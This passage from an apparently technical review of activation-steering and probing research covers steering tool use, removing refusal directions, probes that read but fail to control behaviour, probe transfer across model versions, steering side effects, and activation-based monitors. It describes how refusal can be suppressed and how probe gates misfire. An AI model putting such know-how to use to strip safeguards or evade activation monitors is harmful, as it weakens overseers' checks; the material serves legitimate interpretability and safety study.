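| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.52 | 2.35 | 2.66 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 0.13 | 1.55 | 2.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.82 | 3.53 | 4.31 |

Adding the vector lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points in four of the models and by 10.6 in Mistral-Small, so most of the tool calls were unnecessary. On questions that need up-to-date information, the vector had less effect, and Mistral-Nemo made as many calls as before.

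The cosine scores don't fit this success. If the vector stood for "no tool", activations at tool steps should point clearly away from it. In unsteered runs, reasoning steps had cosine scores near zero, as one might expect. Tool steps tended to score below zero, but the scores were widely spread in two clusters, and many were positive. In Llama-3.1-70B, activations at tool steps were almost perpendicular to the vector and hard to distinguish from those at reasoning steps.

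Chen and colleagues suggest that the format reduces the decision to use a tool to a single token. Changing the activation at that token could then be enough to change the behaviour, even if tool use has no consistent direction. In one control, they applied the vector to Llama-3.1-8B in a format where the model writes its next action in a JSON field and the heading "Code" never appears. Tool calls still fell by 64 per cent. In another, they renamed the heading "Action_B", and calls fell by 70 per cent. The vector therefore doesn't just suppress the word "Code". But in all of these formats the model still writes its next action in one place, so the controls can't show that the effect depends on that place. A better test would be to steer at other tokens, or to let the model call tools in free text.

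In a further comparison, Chen and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B on 200 maths problems with several vectors of equal length. They also measured how well each direction separates "Code" headings from "Reasoning" headings, using the AUC, the probability that a random example of one kind scores higher than a random example of the other (0.5 is chance level).

| Direction | AUC | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
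| Difference of means | 0.945 | 0.24 |
| Probe | 1.000 | 1.24 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.68 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.76 |

If the unsteered model made about 3.5 calls per problem here, as it did in the main test, even a push of this size in a random direction halved that number. That fits with the token being sensitive, but it also means that part of the effect has little to do with the reference direction.

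The AUC of 0.945 suggests a simpler explanation for the puzzling cosine scores, although it may have been computed on different texts. An offset shared by all activations can keep raw cosine scores near zero even when the direction separates two groups perfectly. In the one model where Chen and colleagues checked this, the scores were probably informative but lacked a sensible zero point. Centring the activations and computing the AUC on held-out examples would show whether that is the case.

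*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can also control a model without being readable. These vectors make a model carry out a task, such as naming the category a word belongs to. Some steered with over 90 per cent accuracy, although converting them into likely output words gave nothing coherent. The paper suggests that such a vector determines what later layers compute but doesn't contain the answer. Converting a vector into words is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will steer.

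### Inducing a behaviour without being able to suppress it

Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, while removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Success in one test is only weak evidence of success in the other. For example, suppose a model refuses when either of two signals is strong, one along v₁ and one along v₂. Adding v₁ makes the model refuse, but removing v₁ doesn't stop a refusal that comes from v₂. If the model instead refuses only when both signals are strong, removing v₁ stops every refusal, but adding v₁ on an ordinary prompt doesn't cause one.

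In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions it takes to pass both tests. They built sets of one, two, three and five directions from 200 pairs of examples, then either added a weighted combination of the directions to the activation or removed everything in the activation that lies along any of them. They counted a steered answer as a success only if it was also coherent. By their definition, a behaviour needs t directions if both kinds of control improve up to t directions and then level off.

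The study compared two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The examples for safety refusal were harmful and harmless requests, while those for general refusal were refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless questions. Two of the four removal tests used an instruction to refuse everything, one with harmful requests and the other with harmless ones.

One direction was enough to induce and suppress safety refusal in both models, and quite different directions worked about equally well. General refusal was harder to control. On Llama, adding directions stopped helping after about three, and removing as many as five had little effect in any of the four test settings. On Qwen, removing directions changed the refusals but also made many answers incoherent. Removing the safety directions did little to stop a model told to refuse everything.

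Wang and colleagues may be right to conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal, but their method made removing the general directions less likely to succeed. They took the safety directions from the end of the prompt, but the general directions from the last token of a finished answer, where an activation may reflect that the model has just written a refusal and not how it decided to refuse. They also searched for the best layer and strength when adding directions, but by default removed them only from the middle third of the layers, so later layers could write the signal back. Taking the general directions from the end of the prompt and removing them at every layer would show how much of the failure is due to these choices.

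### A readable score that gives no control

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) is the clearest example of a score that tracks something the model seems not to use. People tend to take more risks after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett tested whether Gemma 3 4B makes this distinction when it chooses a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. A difference-of-means direction computed from 756 pairs of prompts separated "settled" from "paper" outcomes, including in new prompts that another model wrote.

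Walsh and Barkett found little evidence that the score predicted wagers once they controlled for the subject of the prompt, the amount of money and similar factors. With these controls, a projection one standard deviation higher went with a wager 5 francs larger, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 84 francs before. Within matched pairs, the differences in projection and wager had a correlation of only 0.07.

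Steering didn't help either. Positive strengths push towards "settled" and negative ones towards "paper".

| Strength | Mean change in wager (francs) | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.8 | 0 |
| 50 | +7.2 | 0 |
| 75 | +8.2 | 0 |
| 100 | +15.2 | 0 |
| 150 | +12.8 | 0 |

Adding and subtracting the direction both raised the wager slightly, which looks like a general effect of disturbing the activations. Walsh and Barkett also asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled or on paper. It was right about 52 per cent of the time, and steering hardly changed that. The information was in the activations, but the model apparently didn't use it even to answer this question.

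However, the steering may have been too weak. The number of usable answers was almost the same at every strength, so even the strongest steering did not noticeably disrupt the output. The sycophancy study described earlier tried strengths of up to 5,000 on a Gemma model. Raising the strength until the text degrades would show whether the direction has no effect or only needed stronger steering.

Directions from probes seem especially prone to this failure. In the comparison on Llama-3.1-70B above, the probe separated the headings perfectly, but steering along its direction left five times as many tool calls as steering along the difference of means. To see how this can happen, suppose the averages of two groups differ by (3, 1), and the two entries vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The best linear classifier divides each difference by that entry's variance, giving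 weights of 3/100 = 0.03 and 1/0.01 = 100. It relies almost entirely on the second entry because that entry is less noisy. If later layers respond only to the first entry, steering along the probe's weights will do almost nothing.

Other studies report similar gaps:

- *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make answers correct more often, including a probe's weights and the difference of means. None worked consistently on new questions, though the tests were small.
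- *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found a probe that read the model's attitude to risk accurately but was no use for changing it.
- *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) cites work in which directions from probes detected signs of hallucination but failed to correct it.

Reaching a target score doesn't prove control either. *RAPTOR* (2026) chooses the steering strength at each layer so that a probe's estimated probability reaches 0.9999. This nearly always works, but the study still uses a judge model to grade the text, because the probability alone doesn't establish the text's quality.

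*From Behavior to Mechanism* gives an example of a probe score that predicts behaviour. It compared six models on everyday requests that are in some tension with common values, such as drafting an unkind message. Llama-3.3-70B answered 42 of 100 such requests with a clarifying question and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 60 that way, while the other four models each did so for at most 5. Only Llama had weights the study could use. A probe on the last prompt token predicted which requests would get a clarifying question with 87 per cent accuracy (50 is chance). A probe on a much smaller Llama, which had not written any of the answers, reached 72 per cent, so the first probe was probably detecting, in part, how ambiguous the request was.

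The study then steered the model on 50 held-out requests at seven strengths from −12 to 12. At strength 12, the added vector is about as long as a typical activation at that layer. The share of requests that the model answered with a clarifying question rose steadily with strength, from 0 per cent at −12 to 40 per cent without steering and 86 per cent at 12. Removing the direction at all 80 layers cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 across the 50 requests, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data swapped roles. Removing a random direction instead resulted in 19 and 23.

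The study steered with a difference of means, not along the probe's direction as the abstract can suggest, so its result doesn't contradict the failures of probe directions above. The difference of means was also more stable than the direction from a regularised regression, although both separated held-out requests about equally well. When each method was applied separately to the two halves of the data, the two difference-of-means vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.82, while the two regression directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.29.

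### A direction from an earlier version of the model

Developers regularly replace a model with a new version trained from the same base, and keeping the old directions would save the work of recomputing them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

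The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. The table gives the probe's AUC on kinds of prompt it was not trained on, and the angle between the old and new differences of means.

| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: angle | AUC | Chat: angle | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 33.6° | 0.872 |
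| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 24.2° | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 17.4° | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 17.1° | 0.938 |

Distillation rotated the harmfulness direction by 17 to 35 degrees but changed the AUC by only −0.011 to +0.027. Larger rotations didn't reliably come with larger drops in AUC. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness.

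A rotation of 30 degrees sounds more damaging than it is. If both groups of activations form round clouds of equal size, with averages d′ standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. A probe that is off by an angle θ sees the averages only d′ cos θ apart. For the distilled Qwen2.5-14B, a newly trained probe has an AUC of 0.923, so d′ is 2.02. A rotation of 31.2 degrees reduces this to 1.72, which gives an AUC of 0.889. The old probe actually scored 0.903, so some of the rotation must have been in directions that it ignores.

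The threshold is less stable than the ranking. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these requests on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones, even though the AUC barely changed. A gate that kept the old threshold would open more often on harmless requests, and measuring the AUC would not reveal this.

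Changing the prompts can affect a probe's results more than changing the model. With the same base model and probe, a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. The probes' lead over a text-only classifier also shrank, from 0.15–0.20 AUC on XSTest to 0.03–0.20 on OR-Bench.

Tsatsos did not measure the models' behaviour. A successor could recognise harmful requests as well as its base model but refuse many more of them. The score would then transfer, but its relation to behaviour would change. The study also did not test steering. The honesty direction that Herbster and colleagues built before fine-tuning Llama still worked afterwards, which is encouraging, but that is only one behaviour in one model.

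### Side effects on other behaviours

Adding a steering vector v can change several other behaviours as well as the intended one. The score along v doesn't measure these side effects because it covers only one direction. If another behaviour has direction u, and both u and v are unit vectors, adding αv immediately changes the projection onto u by α(u · v). For example, a cosine of 0.2 between the two directions and a strength of 20 give a change of 4. Later layers can add effects that this calculation misses, so the only reliable check is to test the other behaviours directly.

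Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, did this on a large scale. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias. They then tested the models on 18 datasets, which also cover reasoning, morality, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy. Their measure of side effects is

√(average of (result with steering − result without)²)

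taken over the datasets that steering was not meant to affect. Squaring stops improvements and losses from cancelling out, but the average can still hide a severe effect. If one of ten datasets falls by 30 points and the others don't change, the measure is only 9.5.

Social behaviours declined most, by up to 76 per cent. Suppressing refusal also reduced performance on moral judgements by up to 26 per cent, though this varied greatly between models. Steering against hallucination shifted political views, by 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another. Reasoning changed by less than 2 per cent on average. Many steering studies check only knowledge and reasoning, so they would have missed nearly all of these effects.

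The largest and most consistent changes came from suppressing refusal, which an attacker would want to do, so these results may overstate the side effects of more benign steering. Siu and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that behaviours interfere because their directions overlap.

As a precaution, the researchers rejected any setting that changed the model's output probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. They also tried replacing the filter with a gate like the one in CAST. When they steered refusal, the gate kept nearly the full intended effect with much smaller side effects. The gate worked badly for bias because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to set it up, so it opened when it should have stayed closed.

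Steering Llama against one kind of hallucination made it more biased, worse at moral judgements and more willing to answer harmful requests, even with a gate. A gate can only prevent side effects on prompts where it stays closed. The MMLU loss that Herbster and colleagues saw on Llama had a similar cause. Their honesty boundary let the correction act on neutral text.

### What to check before relying on a score

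Optimising against a score can change the score without changing the behaviour, so any score that has served as a target needs a separate measure of the behaviour. The other failures suggest these checks:

1. Centre the activations and compute the AUC on held-out examples before deciding that a score is unreadable.
2. Compare scores with behaviour within matched pairs, and compare the score with a classifier that sees only the text.
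3. Add and subtract the direction at increasing strengths until the text degrades, so that a weak push doesn't pass for a direction with no effect.
4. Remove the direction at every layer, and repeat each test with random directions.
5. Test social and moral behaviour as well as reasoning while steering is on.
6. Set the threshold again whenever the model or the kind of prompt changes.

Monitoring doesn't require a chosen direction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that outputs and written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as models become more capable.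 Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.
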